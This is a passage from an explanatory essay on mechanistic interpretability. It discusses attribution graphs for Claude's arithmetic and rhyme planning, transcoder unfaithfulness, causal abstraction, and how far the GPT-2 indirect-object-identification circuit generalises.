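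The "6 + 9" feature was active in some unexpected places, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token was the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the team replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" ones, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the same part of the calculation outside explicit sums, although the graph doesn't show how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition.

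### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the third case, Claude completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to write most of the line without a rhyme in mind and look for a suitable word at the end, which a model that produces one token at a time could do.

Researchers traced "rabbit", the last word of a rhyming couplet by Claude, back to features that were active on the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted the final word. Neither word appears in the first line, so these features revealed a possible ending several words before Claude wrote it.

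A representation of "rabbit" might predict the ending without helping to write the rest of the line, so the team also traced the word "like" in the middle of it. The same "rabbit" features promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit" instead. The researchers also suppressed the features for both words and injected one for "green" at different positions. This affected the last word only when they intervened at the line break.

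They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Without an injection, they found features for planned words only about half the time. In the other cases, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Claude may not have planned the line.

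### Tests of rhyme planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of planning in open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also worked on the Claude study. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context in which the word fits (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the activations is not enough, because a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later outputs but doesn't need a plan to produce them.

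A simple test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model must already have selected "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for the noun were active before the model produced the article. Ablating them made the models worse at choosing "an", and raising them to five times their normal activity corrected many failures. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers prevented other features from responding, so the noun features worked mostly through those other features.

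Hanna and Ameisen tested models on the first lines of 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its circuit, by contrast, showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

The researchers then suppressed the sound features on the first line and injected those from another couplet. In the larger models, this produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. The intervention also changed the words before the rhyme. To check whether the new wording made the new rhyme more likely, they removed the last word from the steered and original lines and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in each, so the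 new wording had not helped.

This also matters for the Claude result, because a change in the earlier words isn't enough to show backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues have better evidence, since their example lines lead naturally to the new ending, but they didn't report this comparison. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features in the largest Qwen model that prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", and planning increased with model size in their tests. Claude may plan whole lines because it is more capable, but the ability to rhyme doesn't imply a plan like the one in the rabbit example.

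Models of similar size also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". The feature is also active on the line break after a couplet's first line, and steering there can change the next rhyme. It isn't active on the line break after the second line, when there is nothing left to rhyme. A corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active on the first line break, and steering there doesn't change Llama's rhyme.

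A negative result can also come from the choice of tool. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that six standard steering methods failed to expose a planning circuit in small open models, while steering with cross-layer transcoder features succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer. They could steer the rhyme with these transcoders, so the transcoders clearly captured part of the mechanism, but might have missed features that would have revealed more planning.

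### How often tracing succeeds, and how much is error

Lindsey and colleagues obtained "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is difficult to quantify, and the figure rests on their own judgement rather than a fixed test. They chose their published cases from the successes, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. As with hand-picked features, we can't infer from the three cases how often Claude computes in these ways.

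Reconstruction error is one obstacle. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to assess individual graphs. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that travels through features all the way from the input tokens to the output.

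On one prompt for the 18-layer model, "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. So about a fifth of the important inputs came from error nodes, and 39% of the influence on the output couldn't be traced back to the text. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input is unexplained at each step, only 0.8² = 0.64 of the influence can be traced through two steps. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score fell to 0.37, as expected with longer paths.

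These figures are for a single prompt, and unusual text can produce mostly error nodes. The researchers scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request to write malware, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal.

Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and these are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Because the suppressed features don't appear in the Jordan graph, the researchers had to compare it with a graph for an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find this circuit.

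### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph includes the information that attention heads move but doesn't explain why they attend where they do, which is sometimes the most important part. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats the word "Aunt". Claude predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show that attention heads attend to that token because it followed the same word before, a mechanism that researchers had already worked out in much smaller models.

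The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. When asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct. With further work, the researchers found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, but the researchers had to guess at much of the remaining mechanism. They found many cases in which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless". Tests of the graphs usually don't reveal the problem, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

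In principle, features can explain attention too. Write the vector at the current position as a sum of features fᵢdᵢ, and the vector at an earlier position as a sum of features gⱼdⱼ. Leaving aside errors and constant terms, the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one to the other is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢgⱼ (dᵢ · Qdⱼ)

where Q combines the weights that the head applies to the two positions. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, we would expect a large term for the pair "this word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt".

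The difficulty is that 235 active features at each position produce about 55,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, in which case none of them can be understood in isolation.

In July 2025, Anthropic published *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which describes a method for explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding the results to attribution graphs. The line-break study from later that year shows why this is useful. The central step in the model's computation, comparing the current line length with the maximum width, happens in the attention scores. A graph with frozen attention would have shown only the heads' output after that comparison.

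## Could the network be running a different algorithm from the one the circuit shows?

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, so it explains the original network only if the two compute in the same way. They may not, even if their outputs match. One program might sort a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, and another by sorting each half and merging the halves, yet both return the same list. A replacement model is behaviourally faithful if it reproduces the network's outputs, and mechanistically faithful if it also reaches them by the same steps.

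Researchers train transcoders to reproduce the output of every MLP layer, so transcoders have to match more than the network's final output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to forcing two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after each step, which would probably make them the same program. But a transcoder can still use a different algorithm from the network within a single layer, and Olah built a small example in which it does.

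### A transcoder that memorises an input

The original network in this example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned essentially the same neurons as the original network. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and produces all three outputs at once. The original network has no such feature, since it handles every number separately.

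The sparsity penalty explains the difference, because one memorised feature can replace the three separate features that would otherwise have to be active on the repeated input. The transcoder also changed its features for the three individual numbers so that they stayed inactive on that input.

An example with invented weights and non-negative inputs shows what can go wrong. The memorised feature has activity ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which it adds to each of the first three outputs. The feature for the first number has activity ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the features for the second and third numbers follow the same pattern.

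| Input | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |

If most training inputs resemble the first two rows, the average error is small even though the transcoder has learned a different function, as the last two rows show.

Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and it doesn't show how often this happens in language models. But the conditions for it are common. Memorised features became more likely with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty, and ordinary text contains many repeated passages. Language models also memorise some of those passages, in which case a memorised feature would be correct. Even a good description of the feature doesn't show whether the language model memorised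 the passage too.

One possible remedy is to compare how the original network and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. In the original network, changing one number affects only its own output, but in the transcoder, near the repeated input, it affects all three outputs. When Olah added a training penalty for such differences, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly wrong. Olah doesn't think a perfect match should be the goal in real networks. If features share neurons, they will have small side effects on each other, and a clean description should probably leave these out.

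### Missing steps

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in an early layer can also write to the outputs of later layers. Suppose a network computes an intermediate result in its first layer and uses it in the second. The transcoder may be able to write the second layer's result directly from the first, and so avoid the training penalty for another active feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small network that computes logical functions with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits, and its outputs still matched the network's.

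Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. When each layer has its own transcoder, the graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph does not show this back-and-forth. If the back-and-forth also happens in the network, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but wrong about the steps.

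A step missing from a cross-layer graph may therefore still exist in the network. A step that appears in the graph is better evidence, particularly when an intervention confirms it, as replacing the Texas features with California ones did in the Dallas example. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the swapped features belonged to the transcoder, but the new answer, Sacramento, came from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that didn't appear. They think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

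### How changes spread through both models

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. They then ranked pairs of features twice, by influence in the graph and by measured effect. The correlation between the rankings was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features most influence which others.

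In a stricter test, they made the same change to the activations of both models and compared what happened in later layers. One layer on, the two resulting shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the direction of the shift. Even if we could rescale the predicted shift to the best possible length, a cosine of 0.8 would leave

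1 − 0.8² = 0.36

of the squared length unexplained.

Over further layers, the predicted direction of the shift got gradually worse, and its predicted size could become very wrong. The team suspects that this is because the replacement model keeps the network's rescaling factors fixed, while the original network recalculates them after every change. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, but they predicted the direction slightly less accurately and made larger errors in size.

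A graph is therefore more reliable for a feature's effects in the next layer or two than for its effects ten layers later. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

### A test on a mechanism researchers already knew

If researchers already know how a network does something, they can check whether circuit tracing finds the same mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tried this with GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had traced part of this ability to a set of MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of years before it.

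Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. Its researchers built a graph for the 1711 sentence, picked out the graph's most influential features, and varied the starting year to see how each feature affected every possible ending.

In the graph, the strongest input to the answer "18" came from a feature that is active on later years in passages full of dates. "Greater than" would be a poor description of this feature, because its effect hardly depended on the starting year. It raised the scores of most numbers above 12, especially those above 60, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature did depend on the starting year, but it was active only for years ending in about 06 to 14. It promoted endings between 10 and 30 and lowered the scores of larger ones, even though those are also greater than the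 starting year.

Several features of this kind could still produce the right answer together. One might favour large numbers in general, while others handle particular ranges of starting years. That would resemble a lookup table, whereas each of the known neurons does something close to the full comparison over a wide range of years. Someone who saw only the 1711 graph and the features' top examples could easily miss this difference.

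The test doesn't prove that the transcoder is wrong about the whole mechanism, because Goodfire selected the clearest features by hand and measured each one's effect in isolation, and the account based on neurons is incomplete. But although the researchers found the relevant, describable features they were looking for, some of them lacked the central property of the known neurons.

### When an intervention changes which features are active

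An attribution graph starts from the features that are active on a prompt. If an intervention changes which features are active, the graph can no longer predict the result correctly. Li measured how often this happens in five pairs of public TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Each pair covered two neighbouring layers of a small Pythia model. Zeroing one feature in the first layer changed which features were active in the second in 74–89% of cases.

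To see why this is so common, suppose an SAE keeps only the two features with the highest scores, and the top three scores are 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.03, to 0.99. The third feature now takes the second's place, so the second feature's activity drops from 1.02 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 1.00. A standard attribution graph would predict that the second falls to 0.99 and the third stays at 0.

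When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activity. Li's correction predicts the new score of every feature, including the inactive ones, and then selects the highest scores again. On a pair of SAEs for Pythia 70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

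However, the corrected graph was worse than the standard one at predicting the model's output on a verb-agreement task. Li put both sets of predicted activities back into the model and measured its preference for a singular or plural verb. The average error was 0.146 with the standard graph and 0.285 with the corrected one. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which was also lower than the corrected graph's.

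The example with three scores also explains this result. If the two features that swap places have perpendicular directions, the SAE's reconstruction moves by

√(1.02² + 1.00²) ≈ 1.43

although the intervention may have barely moved the network's activation. The reconstruction error must then change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. Li's test kept that error fixed, so nothing cancelled the large jump. In the five pairs, the part of the reconstruction that came from features switching on or off typically changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation itself.

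A standard graph is a poor guide to which features will be active after an intervention, but much of what it misses happens in the SAE rather than in the network. A feature may switch on because the network's activations shifted slightly and crossed a cutoff that exists only in the SAE, without the network taking a new step.

Li tested the effect on outputs with only one task and one pair of SAEs. The problem also depends on the type of SAE. The standard graph's error was only 0.075 on a pair without a fixed number of active features, where activity rises smoothly from zero. The cross-layer transcoders used for Claude have a threshold at which activity jumps, so they could have a similar problem, but Li did not measure this.

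### The strength of an influence is not the function behind it

An attribution graph would be an incomplete explanation even if all its edges were perfectly accurate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) distinguishes it from a computational graph. An attribution graph records how strongly one part of the network influenced another on a particular input, while a computational graph contains the functions that connect the parts, so anyone could run it on a new input.

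Suppose one part of a network has activity a and feeds into a second part, whose activity is either 2a or a² + 1. If a is 1 on the prompt we are studying, both functions give 2, and a small increase in a raises either result by about twice as much. A graph that uses this rate of change would show the same edge for either function. But if a rises to 3, 2a gives 6 and a² + 1 gives 10.

Attention provides a more realistic case. If a head chooses between two tokens, the share of attention that the first one gets is

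1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is the difference between their scores. When s is 5, the first token gets 99.3% of the attention, and a small change in s makes almost no difference. An estimate from the rate of change suggests that reducing s to zero would lower the share by about 0.03. In fact it falls by 0.49, to one half. Bushnaq and colleagues mention this kind of saturation as a known weakness of their own graphs, which connect pieces of the network's weights.

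Transcoder graphs avoid part of the problem because their linear connections and known thresholds let researchers work out how a change would spread through the replacement model. But that model includes values copied from the original network's run on one prompt, so researchers can't use the Dallas graph to find the capital of another city's state. They would have to run Claude again and build another graph.

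Bushnaq and colleagues still consider attribution graphs a useful picture of how information flows, but they object to treating an explanation of the graph as an explanation of the network's computation.

### Many explanations for one small network

The problems described so far come from transcoders and graphs. Even with complete access to a network and no reconstruction error, we could still find that several explanations fit it.

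Here is a network small enough to examine completely. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We could say that h₁ detects whether at least one input is on, h₂ detects whether both are, and the network computes "at least one, but not both". We could also say that the network does binary addition, where h₁ counts the ones, h₂ is the carry, and the output is the last digit of the sum. Both accounts are correct for every possible input.

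In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively for such alternatives in very small networks they had trained on logical functions. They followed two strategies that interpretability researchers use, one of which is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts do. In one network trained on XOR, a function with four possible inputs, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

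The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network that carry out its steps. This didn't give a unique answer either, because several algorithms fitted the same network, and a single algorithm could fit it in several places.

These totals may exaggerate the disagreement, because some interpretations could differ in little more than naming. For example, we could describe h₂ in the network above as detecting "both" when active or "not both" when inactive. Small logical functions also have so few inputs that there is unusually little to test. But a language model has vastly more parts from which to build alternative explanations, and nobody can list all of those explanations.

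A circuit could also perform well because of the search that found it, rather than because of anything the network learned. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier experiments in which researchers switched off parts of untrained vision networks with random weights until what remained performed well.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is an attempt to define exactly when an algorithm correctly describes a network. Atticus Geiger and other researchers developed the idea for neural networks. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's intermediate variables, and intervening on the activations must have results that match those of intervening on the corresponding variables.

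The usual test is to run the network on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. In the XOR network, we can combine h₁ = 2 from the run where both inputs are 1 with h₂ = 0 from the run where both are 0. The network then outputs 2 − 0 = 2. The binary addition account predicts this exactly, since a count of two without a carry leaves 2. The other account predicts "yes", because h₁ = 2 means at least one input is on and h₂ = 0 means they aren't both on. This is also correct if we count any output above one half as "yes".

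Both accounts pass every such test on this network, so both are causal abstractions of it. The first is a coarser version of the second, so they don't contradict each other. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps for which the algorithm predicts the network's answer.

Causal abstraction can also rule out an algorithm, at least for the hidden layer. Suppose the proposed algorithm first computes "a but not b", then "b but not a", and answers yes if either is true. The hidden neurons have the same values when only a is on as when only b is on, so no map could recover the two steps from them.

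It can do so only because this network discards information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the map can be any function. The main assumptions are that the network and the algorithm give the same answers, that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that some activation at each layer leads to every possible answer. The XOR network violates the second assumption, but large language models plausibly satisfy it, since two different texts will rarely produce exactly the same long list of numbers.

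If every input produces unique activations, those activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input, run the algorithm on it, and output the value of any intermediate variable. When an intervention creates a combination of values that no input would produce, the map can select any activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The proof assumes that such activations exist. The map then passes every swap test, but it does so by running the algorithm itself.

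Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this in practice. One standard task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They took language models with random weights, which can't do the task, and trained flexible maps between the models' activations and an algorithm for it. The maps reached 100% accuracy, so by this measure alone, the algorithm perfectly explained models that had learned nothing.

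### What can narrow the choice

The most common reply is to restrict the maps. If a map can only pick out directions in the activations, it can't carry out a complicated algorithm by itself, so a good match must come partly from the network. For example, suppose a layer just passes on the two inputs a and b. A flexible map could compute their XOR itself, making it look as if the layer represents XOR. No single direction can match XOR, because along any direction the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0), whereas XOR gives sums of 0 and 2.

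Allowing only linear maps blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. A linear map could miss a variable stored in some other form. Restrictions also don't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues had to limit their candidate explanations to be able to list them all, and many still fitted.

Researchers can also fix the algorithm and the map, then test them on interventions that weren't used to choose either. Sutter's theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a map chosen from a limited set of experiments may not predict the next one. This test catches maps that have memorised their training examples. It is weaker against a map that has learned the algorithm itself, which may also succeed on new swaps of the same kind. Different kinds of intervention would be more informative, such as changing a variable partway or changing two parts that hadn't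 been changed together before.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a misleading explanation that only a wider range of interventions would expose. A network's weights could be split into one piece per training example, each constructed to produce the right output on its own example. Using only the assigned piece for each example would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, but the pieces would amount to a lookup table. They therefore require that removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces leave the output unchanged. The lookup table fails this test because, when only some of those pieces are removed, the rest interfere with the output.

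Explanations that meet this requirement are also easier to combine. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. But Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict the requirement should be. Someone who searches hard enough for a damaging combination may find one that exploits tiny interactions between parts with no real role, and so reject a good explanation. They suggest focusing on interventions people would realistically want to perform.

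A preference for shorter explanations would also count against lookup tables and, if the length includes the map as well as the algorithm, against Sutter's maps. A two-line algorithm is not a short explanation if connecting it to the network takes another large network. But length is hard to measure. Bushnaq and colleagues look for short descriptions of the weights that a network uses on each input, but they acknowledge that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, whose length they have no general way to measure.

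The shortest explanation may also be wrong. The school method of addition is a shorter explanation of how Claude adds than the parallel paths in its attribution graph, but the interventions supported the parallel paths. So it's reasonable to prefer a shorter explanation only when it has passed the same tests as the longer one.

We could also accept that a network has several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, an explanation may be enough if it lets people predict and change the network's behaviour. The two accounts of the XOR network are harmless in this sense, because one is just more detailed than the other. Olah similarly distinguishes descriptions that are true but needlessly complicated, which take extra effort, from those that get the mechanism wrong, which undermine the main reason for doing this research.

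Explanations that agree on every test so far can still make different predictions about untested cases. In Olah's example, the original network and the transcoder agree on (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so either can be used for those inputs. They differ on (1, 1, 0), and anyone who needs that answer has to know which one is right.

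## Does an explanation found on a few prompts hold for others?

An explanation of how a model handles a few prompts may not hold for other prompts in the same task. Even if it does, we may learn little from it about other tasks or models. Much of the evidence on new prompts comes from one circuit in GPT-2 small, the most studied circuit in any language model.

### How GPT-2 decides who got the drink

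The circuit completes the kind of sentence that Sutter and colleagues used with random weights, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of them. The difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

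"Interpretability in the Wild" proposes that GPT-2 small follows a simple algorithm: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. In the paper's account, 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry it out.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
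| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's activation with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the route they were studying, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" shrank. This showed, for example, that the heads that detect the repetition mainly pass on the position of the first "John", not the name. Replacing the position information reduced the preference almost as much as replacing the activations of the S-inhibition heads themselves.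 Replacing the names but keeping the positions had less than a tenth of that effect.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, or whether its 26 heads are enough, by replacing the output of each remaining head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The circuit's average score difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

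A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If a network has two identical circuits and either one is enough to produce the answer, each would pass the faithfulness test alone. In a real example, the team removed all three name movers and the score difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

They therefore added a test of completeness. Let F be the average score difference, M the model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing K should affect the circuit and the model equally, so

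|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when the team removed random sets or whole groups. When they searched for the most damaging sets, however, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

The third test, minimality, checks whether every head is needed. Removing any one head changed the score difference by at least 1% of its original value, once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads. They could choose a different set for each head, so the test is fairly lenient.

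A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so we can't use the 87% figure to decide which better describes the model. The explanation also leaves out the MLP layers, which the team kept intact throughout. The model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model identifies the giver by detecting a repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The explanation correctly predicted a weakness,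 although the team acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit.

The circuit itself did not have this weakness. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the circuit significantly outperformed the full model on sentences with both names repeated. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, the same head attends mostly to the second "John", because the heads that detect repetition are active mainly there. The circuit therefore still suppresses "John", which is the wrong answer.

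On these sentences, the algorithm, the circuit and the model all behave differently. Taken literally, the algorithm removes both names and leaves no answer. The circuit reliably outputs "Mary", and the model often does too, but it makes many more mistakes than before. The circuit therefore no longer describes the model, even though its accuracy alone would suggest that it generalises well.

### How much the score depends on the test

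Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the circuit's faithfulness again under different conditions. The score is

100 × (score difference of the circuit) / (score difference of the model)

so 100% is a perfect match, and a circuit that prefers the right name more strongly than the model does scores above 100%.

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. The score fell when they ablated at every position, and when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average. The score was higher for sentences that name the giver first.

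The score even depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's score difference by the model's. In an invented example, the model's score difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

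A good average can also hide a poor match on every prompt, as the invented example shows. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If researchers describe a circuit as a set of connections, they should ablate connections. Other choices change what the circuit has to explain. For example, one tiny transformer with a known program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. That connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers set its activation to zero, which breaks the program, but not if they replace the activation with one from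 another input, which changes nothing.

Both circuits are correct, but they answer different questions. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be informative if it comes with a precise description of the test.

### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar ideas into statistical tests:

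- Equivalence: on random prompts, the circuit and the model should each outperform the other about half the time, within ten percentage points.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to the circuit.

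They tested six circuits. The two programmed into a network by hand passed all three tests. A small transformer's circuit for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did the circuit for the "greater than" task that Goodfire later used.

The equivalence test is very strict, so failing it doesn't make the IOI circuit worthless. A circuit that recovered exactly 87% of the model's score difference on every prompt would lose every comparison, even though it behaved similarly. The IOI circuit was also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect on faithfulness, and about half of those in the "greater than" circuit.

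### Can SAE features represent the names?

The IOI task is also a useful test for SAEs because researchers have a good idea of what the features should represent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used three variables: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first. They wrote the activation on a sentence as

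average + (recipient = Mary) + (giver = John) + (recipient comes first)

where each bracket stands for a vector. To find the vector for "recipient = Mary", they averaged the activations on all sentences where Mary is the recipient and subtracted the average over all sentences. These supervised features reproduced the model's behaviour well and let the team change one variable while mostly leaving the others alone. They therefore set a standard for SAEs, which have to find features without being told the variables.

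SAEs of the original design, trained only on IOI sentences, rebuilt the activations well enough for the model to do the task, but SAEs trained on general text did not. Many features from both kinds of SAE had clear descriptions in terms of the three variables.

For the editing test, the researchers removed one SAE feature and added another, then checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did with activations from a sentence that had the new name or order. They also measured how much of the original activation the edit replaced, since a feature that represented the whole sentence could pass the test by replacing all of it. The original SAE design did much worse than the supervised features, and even worse when trained on general text. Newer designs trained on IOI sentences, especially those that keep a fixed number of features active, came close to the supervised features.

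SAEs can therefore find the variables of a known algorithm, at least under favourable conditions. The successful SAEs were trained only on sentences from a few templates, and the best design had three active features, matching the number of variables. Researchers who study an unfamiliar behaviour usually have an SAE trained on general text and no list of variables to check it against.

### Does the same circuit appear in every example?

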